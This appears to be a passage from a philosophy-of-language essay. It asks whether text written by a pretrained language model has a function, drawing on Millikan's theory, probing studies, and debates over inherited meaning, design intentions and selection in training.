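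Chess is convenient for this because stronger players have higher Elo ratings. Karvonen trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, against 69.3% on the same network with random weights. Karvonen also took the model's average activity in 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". Subtracting a skill vector from the model's activity reduced its win rate against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding one raised the rate only to 72.3%.

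Adding skill had a much larger effect when games began with 20 random moves, raising the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves resembled weak play, so the model continued as weak players would. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) also reports that chess language models tend to follow weak moves with weaker ones and strong moves with better ones.

On the matching view, a bad move can be the right output. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. The model takes the rating as an input, so it doesn't have to infer the player's skill from earlier moves. The study uses more than a million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 features of the position, such as threats to particular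 pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy varied little across the ratings. In the same kind of position, the model chose the best move 14.4% of the time for players rated below 1200 and 89.4% of the time for those rated 1800 to 1999. Retraining only the final layer, separately for each feature, raised the 14.4% figure to 82.8%. Apparently the information needed for a better move was available even at the low rating, and the rating changed how the model used it.

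Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for similar effects in ordinary text, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for the author's party in the activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Given one tweet from each party, a probe would rank them correctly about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time, though Tam points out that the two figures measure different things and that many tweets aren't partisan. Pushing the activity in the Republican direction changed what the model wrote. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a real Republican congressman in a quotation that Tam couldn't trace. The effects were uneven, and removing the partisan component left some completions with a clear political lean. The model had further training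 after pretraining, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretrained models.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six pretrained models and their further-trained versions could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers didn't, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In a pilot study with commercial models, the two that had written the AI chat messages identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written. Simple classifiers based on word sequences also separated the texts well. So a probe may succeed because clues about the writer are easy to find in the words, even if the model doesn't use those clues for the task.

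Models seem to imitate individual writers less well than broad features such as skill or party. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), several models imitated reviewers, and an authorship test attributed the imitations to the intended reviewer only 0–3% of the time. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models continue an author's narrative. The models captured surface style but had difficulty with deeper traits, and larger models still had this difficulty.

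The chess and partisanship experiments show that internal features associated with a writer can affect a model's output. This is some evidence that the model responds to the writer by way of the text, but it doesn't show that matching the writer is the model's function. A footprint's depth depends on the walker's weight, but footprints don't have the function of recording weight. Williams separates the question of whether a model's processing responds to an internal structure from the question of whether the model succeeds because that structure corresponds to something outside it. For a pretrained model, answering the second question requires testing whether a closer correspondence makes its outputs more probable as continuations. Karvonen measured wins and Tam measured changes in political content, which may go with better or worse prediction. For example, a model that wins more games after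 a series of weak moves may be a poorer match for the players who make such moves.

Millikan's rule about generality also supports the view that the model matches the prompt rather than the writer. Pretraining text includes price lists, timetables and the output of computer programs, which often have no writer whose beliefs or skill would help predict the next token. Good predictions lower the loss on these texts just as they do on letters and stories. The most general description of what the model does therefore mentions the earlier text. Tracking a writer is one way of fitting that text, much as carrying digits is a way of adding.

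### The probabilities and the words

If the prompt is the adaptor, it is still unclear whether the adapted device is the model's probabilities or the words that a separate program draws from them. Suppose that reports like the one above continue with "dry" 70% of the time and with "wet" the rest of the time. If the model gives "dry" a probability of q, its average loss will be:

average loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

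With natural logarithms, this is about 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.61 if q is 0.7, and 0.76 if q is 0.9. It is lowest when q, the model's probability, equals the 0.7 frequency in the reports. So the model's probabilities can match human text by equaling its frequencies. The drawn word can't match it in the same sense, because a single "wet" can't be split 70–30.

The history of pretraining is also a reason to treat the probabilities as the adapted device, since the loss depended on them and never on a word the model wrote. Williams describes the network's output in pretraining as a probability distribution, and also says that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. But producing a continuation from the distribution requires a rule for choosing words, which the loss doesn't supply.

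One possible rule is to always choose the most likely word. The text would then have a definite relation to the probabilities. But the model would forecast a dry Wednesday in every such report, whereas three in ten of the human reports say "wet". Each report might look fine by itself, but together they wouldn't match what people write.

A defender could instead say that a drawn text fits if it is typical, meaning that its words are on average about as surprising as those of human texts of that kind. Requiring the text to be probable wouldn't work, because every long text is improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole sequence is about 6 in 10^61. A single text can pass or fail the typicality test, and an unlucky series of draws can produce one that fails. But pretraining didn't select models for writing typical texts. Models may well write them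 because their probabilities are good, but so far that looks like a useful side effect.

The text might also be a second adapted device, made with the help of the first. Millikan allows such chains. A baby sea otter learns to eat whatever its mother eats, and if she eats sea urchins, the state it acquires has the derived function of making it collect and eat sea urchins. The model's probabilities might likewise have the function of guiding the draw. But the otter's learning mechanism presumably spread because young otters ate what they had learned to eat, whereas pretraining scores only the probabilities. By Roloff's conditions, the probabilities have a derived function of guiding the draw only if the model has a function beyond producing them. The people who attach a sampling program to the model do want it to write, but if that gives the model the further function, the text would get its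 function at least partly from them.

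## Second view: the words bring their functions with them

On the matching view, the model's half of the swindler's letter can have a function only if the model has one to pass on, but another account doesn't require this. Millikan's rough definition also gives functions to copies of things that survived because of what they did, and most of the words and sentence forms in the letter are very old. If the model copies them, they may keep their functions, just as a photocopy of a warning sign is still for warning people.

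Grindrod's argument that outputs are meaningful is a version of this account. It depends on the functions of words, so it is also relevant to the letter's function.

### Why people keep using a word

In *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*, Borg (2018) uses the word "dog" to explain Millikan's theory of language. Speakers use the word to draw attention to dogs. They would eventually stop if hearers never thought of dogs when they heard it, and hearers would stop responding that way if speakers never used it in connection with dogs. Both habits survive because speakers and hearers gain from the exchange often enough. Millikan calls the effect that keeps both habits going a stabilising function.

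Sentence forms have stabilising functions too. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, Millikan says the function of the indicative mood, the form of ordinary statements such as "The fee is due on Friday", is to produce true beliefs in the hearer. The beliefs have to be true because hearers who gained nothing from believing statements would stop believing them, and speakers would then have little reason to make any. Commands are for getting the hearer to comply, and questions are for getting true answers.

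A sentence form, like a mating display, can keep its function even if it usually fails to perform it. A child will keep pestering a parent for treats if the parent occasionally gives in. Similarly, statements can keep their function even if people often lie, as long as enough statements are true.

The commentary *Conventions and belief-desire psychology* objects that Millikan underestimates how far the interests of speakers and hearers diverge. Swindlers and their victims are an example. But her account of the indicative requires only that the two sides' interests overlap often enough, and swindlers rely on hearers' habit of believing what they are told, which more honest speakers maintain. Borg suspects, more generally, that the idea of an effect that something was "selected for" doesn't carry over properly from biology to language. The comparison is looser for language, since we don't count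 a word's descendants as we can an organism's. But speakers stop using words that hearers don't respond to, and that resembles selection closely enough for Millikan's purposes.

### What makes something a copy

Millikan gives a test for copying in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*. A new instance copies earlier ones if its form would have been different had theirs been different in certain ways. The copying needn't be deliberate. People learn how far apart to stand when they talk, and the distance varies between cultures, but few notice that they are following a pattern.

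Two things can look the same without having the same function, as with the glacier's scratches. One form can also belong to two customs. People at a meeting raise their hands both to vote and to ask to speak, and the function of a particular raised hand depends on which earlier ones were its "causes and models".

A language model seems to pass this test. If English speakers had always written "hund" where they now write "dog", the training text would have contained "hund", and so would the model's output. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that models process pieces of text that often aren't words, or even meaningful parts of words. That doesn't prevent copying. A typist also produces "dog" one letter at a time, and the result still depends on how earlier people spelled it.

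The copier doesn't have to understand the word either. Millikan considers a speaker who misunderstands what "Open the door" is for in the public language. Her words still have the function that comes from their history, in addition to whatever she is trying to do with them.

### Grindrod's argument

On Grindrod's reading of Millikan, a word must not only be a copy; its stabilising function must also help to explain why it occurs again on the present occasion. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned". The trail fails this requirement because the match is a coincidence. Grindrod also excludes a bigram model, a simple program that chooses each word based only on the word before it. It might write "number" after "account" because that pair is common, but it would capture very little about why people write either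 word.

A large language model learns from a huge record of people using words for their own purposes. Grindrod argues that, to predict where a word will occur, the model has to become sensitive to the factors that led people to use it, even though nobody has labelled them in the text. Those factors then influence what the model writes. In the swindler's letter, for example, a writer who wants a fee has to say how much it is, so texts of this kind tend to contain a sum at about this point, and the model supplies one. Grindrod holds that a word gets its meaning from "the lineage of the token, and not its mental luggage". He rests the argument on pretraining and regards later feedback training as relatively marginal.

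A model can be sensitive to why people used a word without using the word for that reason. Suppose a film-maker adds a bird's alarm call to the soundtrack because the scene includes a hawk. She has learned when birds give the call, but she uses it because it suits the scene and doesn't care whether it warns any birds. Similarly, pretraining favours a model that predicts "fee" where people wrote "fee", and readers' responses to the model's own words play no part.

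So the function of "fee" explains the model's output only indirectly. It helps explain why people wrote the word where they did, their writing explains the model's weights, and the weights explain the output. Grindrod acknowledges that this differs from the human case, because the explanation depends on a massive analysis of past usage, and describes it as a particular, non-human way of meeting the conditions for meaning.

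An indirect explanation may be enough. When a cell copies the genes involved in building a heart, its copying machinery doesn't respond to whether hearts pump blood, and it copies a harmful mutation just as accurately. Pumping explains why those genes were there to copy, and that is enough to give the next heart the function of pumping. By the same reasoning, a model only needs to copy the word "fee" from people who kept using it because it worked, and doesn't need to detect why they used it.

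This makes Grindrod's conclusion easier to reach, but it removes the contrast with the bigram model, at least for single words. The bigram model also takes its words from people who kept using them because they worked.

Millikan warns that people copy some patterns blindly rather than because of what the patterns do. This isn't a problem for "fee", since human readers and writers keep the word in use whatever models do with it. But a phrase that spread only because models learned it from other models' text would have no stabilising function, however common it became.

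### Borrowed meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) reach a similar conclusion about words without using Millikan's theory. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the word in every printed copy of the book. It would still refer to the poet if a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier that copied it by accident. They call the copies' meaning derivative because it depends on an original that somebody wrote.

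They then consider an even simpler program than Grindrod's, which draws single words at random from human text. They argue that when this program outputs "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet too, since the program has in effect copied it from someone's writing. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would have come together by chance.

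Lederman and Mahowald hold that a new sentence as a whole has derivative meaning only if the process that produced it is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a program that takes a human sentence and swaps the names in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves what made the original a sentence. They think language models also meet the requirement, because their output is overwhelmingly intelligible and models trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

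Millikan's theory explains more simply what unifies such a sentence. Ways of combining words have their own histories and functions, so a writer can copy them just as she copies words. A program that draws words at random copies the words but not their arrangement. A bigram model also copies how neighbouring words are arranged, but it can't make an "or" depend on an "either" ten words earlier. A large language model can reproduce these longer patterns. Grindrod's contrast between large language models and bigram models therefore holds for many sentence forms, though not for words.

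Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, applies the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names to language models. On that account, a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the person originally given the name. Kripke adds that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her use of the name for the animal doesn't refer to the emperor.

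Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that they don't need them to continue a name's use. In Koch's view, a speaker's intention matters only because it keeps the new use continuous with the old, and a model's design also ensures this by making the model use words as its training texts do. Koch requires less than Grindrod, since a model could continue a name's use without any sensitivity to why people use it. This is closer to the way a cell copies genes. However, Koch's argument concerns what a name refers to, which settles little about purpose. For example, a bank's name refers to the same bank in a genuine letter and in a fraudulent one, even though the letters use it for different purposes.

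*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* rejects these proposals because it holds that words have meaning on an occasion only if a speaker's intentions give it to them. It accepts that photocopies usually have meaning, but only because they preserve what the author meant. A handwritten copy of a book with enough mistakes would lose that meaning. This is a good reason to deny that a model's letter inherits any particular author's message, since the model mixes material from countless authors. It is a weaker reason to deny that the words keep their functions, because words have always kept their functions in new combinations. Millikan also defines those functions without mentioning intentions, so she doesn't accept the premise that meaning depends on them.

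In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton replies to the same paper that a text's content lies in what people do with it, such as relying on it, drawing conclusions from it and correcting it. A defender of proper functions can't use this reply, because what readers do with a text afterwards doesn't explain why the text exists.

### The same patterns with other meanings

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also has a thought experiment that seems to threaten any account of inherited meaning. In it, a community speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and its texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as English texts. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and give the same outputs. The paper concludes that models respond to the patterns and not to whether the text is intelligible.

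Grindrod uses a similar case for a different purpose. A model could become very good at predicting text in an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Grindrod takes this as a reason to doubt that pretraining gives a model functions that involve the world, and so looks to the history of the words instead.

A historical theory can accept that the weights would be identical and still hold that the words' functions would differ, because the words were copied from different sources. If somebody photocopies the word "Gift", which is German for "poison", from a German bottle and then from an English parcel tag, the two copies may be indistinguishable, and the photocopier responds to neither meaning. But only the first copy descends from earlier warnings. Similarly, a model trained on English* would write words with English* functions because it copied them from people who used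 them that way. A model trained on the artificial language would have no such functions to copy.

The thought experiment is a bigger problem for Grindrod's extra requirement. If the model's weights would be the same whatever the words were for, it is hard to say that the model has detected what they are for. Grindrod could reply that the functions of English words explain the patterns in English texts, even if something else could have produced the same patterns. Similarly, a flood can explain why a bridge fell even if an earthquake would have left the same rubble. With this reply, Grindrod would keep the indirect explanation but give up the claim that the model's sensitivity to functions is anything more than sensitivity to patterns.

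Ambiguous words raise a related problem. The paper argues that only the speaker's intention can settle whether the bat in "A bat is stuck in the window" is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Both uses of "bat" helped shape the same weights, so the model's word might seem to belong to both lineages or to neither.

Millikan's test for copying can often settle which earlier uses a generated word descends from. Suppose the prompt describes a cave at dusk, and the model adds that a bat flew out. If English speakers had called the animal a "flittermouse", the model would presumably have written "flittermouse". If they had called the sports equipment a "club", it would still have written "bat". So this "bat" descends from earlier uses for the animal. This fits Millikan's view, as described in the commentary *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?*, that people copy the use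 of a form in a particular context, and not merely the form. When the context favours neither use, there may be no answer, but that would affect only some outputs.

### What the words leave open

The functions that words bring with them belong to recurring items, such as words, sentence forms and stock phrases. The sentence "A fee of $4,800 is payable by Friday" could appear in a real lawyer's letter, a swindler's letter, a police warning or a novel. The word "fee" and the form of the statement each keep the same stabilising function in all four. We therefore can't tell from these functions whether the document is for collecting a debt, stealing money, preventing theft or entertaining someone.

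When a person writes a sentence, Millikan holds that it has one function from the history of its form and another from the writer's purpose, and the two can conflict. Her example is a speaker who says "Open the door" only so that the hearer will set off a booby trap above it. The words have the function of getting the hearer to open the door, but the speaker doesn't intend the hearer to open it. Millikan concludes that the utterance has two opposing functions.

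A human swindler's letter contains this kind of conflict in some sentences but not in others. "Your cousin has left you two million dollars" has the form of a statement. Statements are for producing true beliefs, but the swindler wants to produce a false one, so the sentence helps the fraud only if it fails to perform its function. "Tell nobody at the bank" has the form of a command. Commands are for getting people to comply, which is also what the swindler wants, so this sentence helps the fraud by performing its function.

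If the copying argument is right, the statements and commands in the model's half of the letter have the same functions as those in the swindler's half. A statement announcing a fee that nobody owes fails in its function as soon as a reader believes it. But a lawyer's honest mistake about a fee would fail in the same way, so this failure doesn't make cheating people a function of the text. That would be a further function, which the form of the statement can't supply.

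Some copied items are longer than a sentence, and they may include swindlers' stock scripts. But even if the model follows a familiar script, much of what it writes may be new. Lederman and Mahowald note that language models can invent things and names for them. Nothing in the training text links these names to these things, so the names can't have inherited their reference. (Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.) The letter as a whole is also new, so if it has a function, that function must come from whatever produced the letter, which could be the model or the people who use it.

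## Third view: designers, deployers and users supply the function

Someone whose cork has fallen into the bottle may bend a coat hanger into a new kind of hook to get the cork out. The hook has no direct proper function, because it isn't a copy of earlier hooks that worked. On Millikan's theory, it gets its function of removing the cork from its maker's intention. The model's half of the swindler's letter might likewise get a function from the people who built the model, put it into service or typed the prompt.

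### From intentions to tools

In Millikan's theory, intentions have functions too. People have mechanisms for forming desires and intentions, and these mechanisms presumably spread because the resulting actions tended to get people what they needed. An intention to get the cork out is an adapted device of such a mechanism, and its function is to get the cork out. The act of bending the wire and the hook itself both take their functions from that intention.

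Roloff's three conditions fit the hook easily. The intention has the functions of producing the hook and of getting the cork out. It gets the cork out by way of the hook, and it produces the hook in the usual way, by guiding a person's hands. (An ordinary corkscrew also has a direct function, because it is a copy of corkscrews that worked.)

A letter that a swindler writes by hand is like the hook. The swindler means to get money with it, so the letter is for getting money, whatever functions its words have. A swindler who uses a language model chooses only the prompt, and may be surprised by the letter that the model produces.

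That doesn't rule out a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artifact as something that a person makes intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify because the carver doesn't mean to make them, but a person who types half a letter and starts the program does mean to make a text.

It is harder to say whose purpose counts. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers three possible sources of an AI system's purpose, without choosing among them: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system itself, and the goals of people and AI taken together. Philosophers also disagree about ordinary artifacts. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some appeal to designers' intentions and others to users' practices and goals.

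### Wheeler's argument from design

The designers' intentions are central for Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which is a reply to Koch's claim that models continue the human use of a name. Wheeler objects that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could use a shelf of philosophy books in the same way, to count how often "and" occurs, and it wouldn't matter to the count that Kant was expressing thoughts. (Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of its training, though on this point it agrees with the textbooks.)

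Wheeler nevertheless thinks that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false. Its designers made it to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries, and they succeeded. Wheeler says that, in Millikan's terms, the model has a proper function that its designers intended.

Wheeler compares the model to household devices. A thermostat's display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F." The thermostat has no intentions, but the display states a truth, because people designed the device to do that and it is working as they intended. Another example is a printer that reports a nearly empty cartridge.

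In another of Wheeler's examples, a father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and each gets automatic messages from the same bank. A message to "SAMUEL" about shopping for a car refers to a specific one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. Wheeler attributes the reference to a standing intention that the bank and its customers share.

The bank example works for functions as well as for reference. The staff want each customer to act on the offers they receive from the program. With the customer's record as an adaptor, this general purpose gives one message the function of getting the younger Samuel to shop for a car. A person's purpose can therefore give a function to a text that the person has never read. If a fraudster leaves a model running overnight to write a thousand letters, each letter can already have the function of getting money, even though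 no one has read it yet.

Wheeler also imagines an accidental duplicate of a language model, like the molecule-for-molecule double of a person. Nobody designed it, and it was never trained on human writing, so Wheeler concludes it wouldn't be providing truths. But the duplicate lacks both design and training, so the case can't show which matters.

Two other cases separate Wheeler's account from Millikan's theory. Suppose a computer fault starts a training run that nobody ordered, on ordinary human text, and produces a model just like ChatGPT. Or suppose engineers who want a machine that answers questions set its weights at random and, by luck, get the same weights as ChatGPT. Wheeler would probably deny that either model's outputs have meaning, since on Wheeler's account that meaning depends on human posts and on designers who made use of them. Millikan's theory seems to treat the two models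 differently. The model with random weights is for answering questions, because people made it for that purpose, even though their method was foolish. The model from the faulty run has no designer's purpose to inherit, so any function it has must come from its training or from later users.

Wheeler's description of the designers' aim is also too narrow. People ask ChatGPT for stories, and a story isn't defective because it is untrue. More accurately, the designers want the model to give people what they ask for, within limits. But then a particular output's purpose depends largely on the user.

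### A model that nobody has yet made into a product

ChatGPT is a finished product, whereas the model that completes the swindler's letter has only been through pretraining. Suppose its engineers finish pretraining on Friday and plan to start turning it into an assistant on Monday. If someone gives it a quiz question on Saturday, it may reply with nine more, since the web is full of quizzes. That would be a failure in an assistant, but nobody has made this model into one yet.

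Judging by the engineers' intentions, the Saturday model is probably for further training. Writing bad text therefore doesn't make it defective, just as tasting bad doesn't make raw dough defective. The model can have this function without giving its outputs one. Under Roloff's serial condition, the engineers' purpose gives the text a function only if they mean to achieve something through the text. They will make an assistant by changing the model's weights, which need not involve anything it writes on Saturday.

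An engineer might give the model the half-letter on Saturday to find out how it deals with fraud. The test then gives the completed letter its function, which is to show the engineer how the model responds. If a script produces the same letter and nobody meant to use it, the letter may be closer to the carver's shavings.

The engineers may discover that the model can do something they never planned, such as translate Welsh. The encyclopedia entry on artifacts describes a path worn by people walking between a kitchen and a vegetable garden. Nobody meant to make the path, and the entry raises the question of whether noticing and approving of it would make it an artifact, or whether someone would have to maintain it. On Millikan's definitions, approving of the model's ability afterwards doesn't give the existing model a derived function, because the intention has to help produce the item. But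 if the engineers make further copies of the model because it translates well, translating helps explain why those copies exist.

Wheeler's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a purely pretrained model's sentences have the function of telling the truth. They may have other functions, depending on who runs the model and why.

### Deployment functions

At ESPP (2026), the annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Williams proposed an account that includes deployers and users as well as designers. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* is mainly about what the internal states of AI models represent, for example whether a pattern of activity in a language model stands for grapefruit or only for the word "grapefruit". ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's history.)

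Historical theories answer such questions the same way they do for animals. If a pattern of activity in frogs' brains helped earlier frogs thrive by carrying information about flies, it has the function of carrying that information in frogs today, and so it represents flies. Some philosophers say the same of patterns that training selected in an AI model. Williams thinks they have moved too quickly from organisms to artifacts, which people produce and use for their own purposes.

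Williams defines deployment functions at two levels:

- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

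The definition for components is a response to Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). According to Williams, Hurshman denies that the parts of an opaque neural network can get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers don't build these parts by hand and lack the beliefs about how they work that such intentions would require. Nobody can intend one of a million unexamined numbers to help recall the capital of Poland in the way that a watchmaker can intend a spring to drive a wheel.

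Williams replies that people can give a part a function without knowing it exists. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this was the reason, but Williams holds that the minerals still had the function of forming these structures, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

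The concrete fits a historical theory almost as well. If builders kept to a recipe because piers made with it lasted, then later batches were copies of batches that had withstood the sea, and the minerals are part of the reason builders copied them. The theories differ over the first batch. On Williams's definition, its minerals had their function once people put the concrete to use. On a historical theory, they did not have it yet, because the batch was not copied from earlier ones that had lasted.

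Williams argues that a theory of functions for AI representation should meet three requirements:

1. Normativity: a part that doesn't make its contribution should count as malfunctioning, whereas on Cummins's account it merely has a different role.
2. Misrepresentation: a part whose function is to carry information about something should be able to get it wrong.
3. Explanatory relevance: the functions should help with what researchers want to explain when they study a model's insides.

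Williams accepts that historical functions meet the first two requirements but objects to them on grounds of explanatory relevance. Researchers look inside models to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful systems. They usually want to know how a part contributes to the task that people now use the model for, but training may have stabilised that part for something else. Williams concludes that training history is the wrong place to look for the functions that matter to this research.

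This is a good reason to judge a chatbot by what people want from it now, but its training history can still help explain its failures. In Williams's earlier example of Poland's new capital, a chatbot that people use for geography questions fails if it answers "Warsaw", whatever its training rewarded. But the likely cause of the mistake is that training rewarded probable continuations. An engineer who knows this can expect similar mistakes about other recent changes.

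Williams's definitions apply to systems and their components. To extend them to outputs, one could treat the text as a component of a larger system, such as a gang's operation for robbing pensioners. The letter would then have much the same function as on Cummins's account, except that the gang's purpose would set a standard by which a letter that convinces nobody has failed.

### One paragraph, three users

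Suppose a researcher, a novelist and a fraudster each give the same pretrained model the same unfinished letter. All three set the temperature so low that they get the same paragraph. In it, the fee demanded is $4,800 at first and $4,900 two sentences later.

| User | What the paragraph is for | Effect of the inconsistent fee |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Testing whether a spam filter catches such letters | Little, since real letters contain mistakes too |
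| Novelist | Showing readers how a widow sees through a fraud | Helpful, because it gives her something to notice |
| Fraudster | Getting a stranger to pay | Harmful, because it may alert the stranger |

If users' intentions supply the function, the inconsistent fee is a defect only in the fraudster's paragraph. The three functions don't compete, since each user has a separate copy that exists because of that user's purpose.

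The case is different if the paragraph already exists. Suppose an automatic test produced it last year and the fraudster finds it on a disk. The fraudster's intention didn't produce the file, so it gives the file no derived function, just as the bee's dancing mechanism gives none to the nectar. But using a text usually means copying it. The letter that the fraudster prints and posts does exist because of that intention, so it has the derived function of getting money, which the file lacks.

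A historical theorist can accept all of this, since Millikan's own theory gives functions to things that people make on purpose, but would object that the account is incomplete. A deployment function can change whenever someone finds a new use for the model, even though its weights and training stay the same. We can learn from it what a user wants from the paragraph, but not whether the model's own training gave its outputs a function.

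The users' purposes also explain very little about what the paragraph says. The computer did the same calculation for all three users, with weights that were fixed before any of them typed a word. If the fraudster had secretly wanted a recipe, the model would still have written the same demand for a fee. The maker's purpose does explain the shape of the coat-hanger hook. A fraudster's purpose would explain more if they raised the temperature, generated fifty endings and posted the most convincing one, because it would help explain why the victim received that ending rather than another.

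Some philosophers doubt that intentions determine function even for ordinary artifacts. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the view that an artifact's function depends on its maker's intentions "fatally flawed". A historical theorist might give the example of a tonic that its inventor sells as a medicine but that people keep buying because it tastes good. After a century of copying, the theorist would say, the drink's function is to refresh, whatever the inventor intended.

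Users can also write their purposes into the prompt. If the novelist types "Chapter Four" above the half-letter, the model may well continue it differently. But a pretrained model treats the heading as more text to continue, and would write the same thing for a fraudster who typed the same words.

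## Whether training gives the model a function of its own

On the matching view, the model's half of the swindler's letter gets its function from the model, so the view fails if the model has no function to pass on. The view also requires that this function come from pretraining, so a purpose that designers give the model isn't enough. Pretraining may not involve the kind of selection that gave hearts their function.

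### One set of weights and no rivals

Each step of pretraining adjusts the weights by a rule called gradient descent:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate, η, is a small number that keeps the steps short. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48.

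The program doesn't build a second model with a weight of 0.52 and compare the two. It also makes the change whether or not the loss then falls. Each step uses only a small sample of the training text, so a change that improves forecasts for that sample can make others worse. Millikan requires a trait to have won out over actual competitors because of its effects, and there seem to be no competitors here.

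A different training program could make old and new weights compete at every step, by making a small random change to the weights and keeping it only if the loss didn't rise. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows mathematically that when the changes are very small, this kind of training is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, even if there is only one network. But proper functions depend on what actually happened, and the equivalence doesn't give gradient descent a history of selection. A gardener might get a red rose by discarding the paler plants every year, and a biologist might get an identical rose by editing a gene, but only the gardener's rose was produced by selection. One suggestion in the online discussion *optimisation selective versus predictive* is that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take, but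 steps that the program never takes aren't actual competitors.

Selection may not need competitors. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10^25 years to hit on a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, although there is only one lock and nothing reproduces. Arthur calls this cumulative selection, which requires random variation, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity for gains to build up.

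Arthur argues that gradient descent qualifies. Randomly sampling the training text makes the weights vary, weights far from a good setting change faster than weights near one, and a low learning rate provides the continuity. Arthur concedes that the gradient steers the variation and compares this to selective breeding. He includes the example mostly to stimulate ideas.

This may explain how a single network ends up with good weights, but it doesn't seem enough to give the network a function. A marble in a gently shaken bowl appears to meet Arthur's conditions too, since it moves quickly on the steep sides and slowly near the bottom, but its position at the bottom has no function.

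### Copies on other machines

Labs save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training (called checkpoints), start new versions from old ones, and install the finished weights on many servers. These copies have a direct proper function only if an effect of the earlier weights explains why people copied them.

Suppose a lab trains five models from different random starting weights and measures each one's loss on unseen text. It installs the best one on a thousand servers and deletes the others. The thousand copies exist because the original predicted text better than the other four, so predicting text seems to be their direct function. One round of selection may not be enough, since Roloff holds that direct functions require several. A lab that repeatedly picked its best checkpoint and trained new variants from it would come closer to meeting that requirement. If a lab trains only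 one model and copies it because it is the only one available, no selection has taken place.

Roloff points out that the first occurrence of a trait has no function unless a mechanism with a function produced it. By this reasoning, even in the favourable case, the original model has no direct function, though its copies may have one. The same half-letter could then have a function when a server copy writes it but not when the original does.

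Copying and selection may not even be enough to give something a function. Garson discusses an imaginary machine, devised by Kenneth Schaffner, that duplicates ball bearings. Through an accident of its design, smooth bearings are more likely to fall into certain gaps, and the machine copies any that do. Smooth bearings soon outnumber rough ones, but it would be odd to say that their smoothness is for falling into gaps. A defender of the copying argument can reply that labs deliberately choose models that predict well. The function then depends on what the lab was choosing for. If the lab kept the model that customers liked best, the function of that model's copies would be to please customers, even if they also predicted text well.

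### Outlasting competitors

Garson considers the copying requirement arbitrary. Nerve cells don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions. The same goes for learned behaviour. If an infant keeps a piercing cry and drops a softer one because the piercing cry brings its father, the piercing cry has acquired a new function. On this generalised account, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to spread or outlast others in a population.

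Without the words "in a population", the account would give functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away before hard ones, but a rock's hardness isn't for resisting the sea. Garson's earlier answer was that rocks on a beach don't affect how long other rocks last. Critics replied that some rocks do, such as those grinding against one another in a tumbler. Garson's revised account therefore requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to use common resources, so that one member's use helps or hinders another's. This includes animals drinking from the same pool but excludes rocks in a tumbler.

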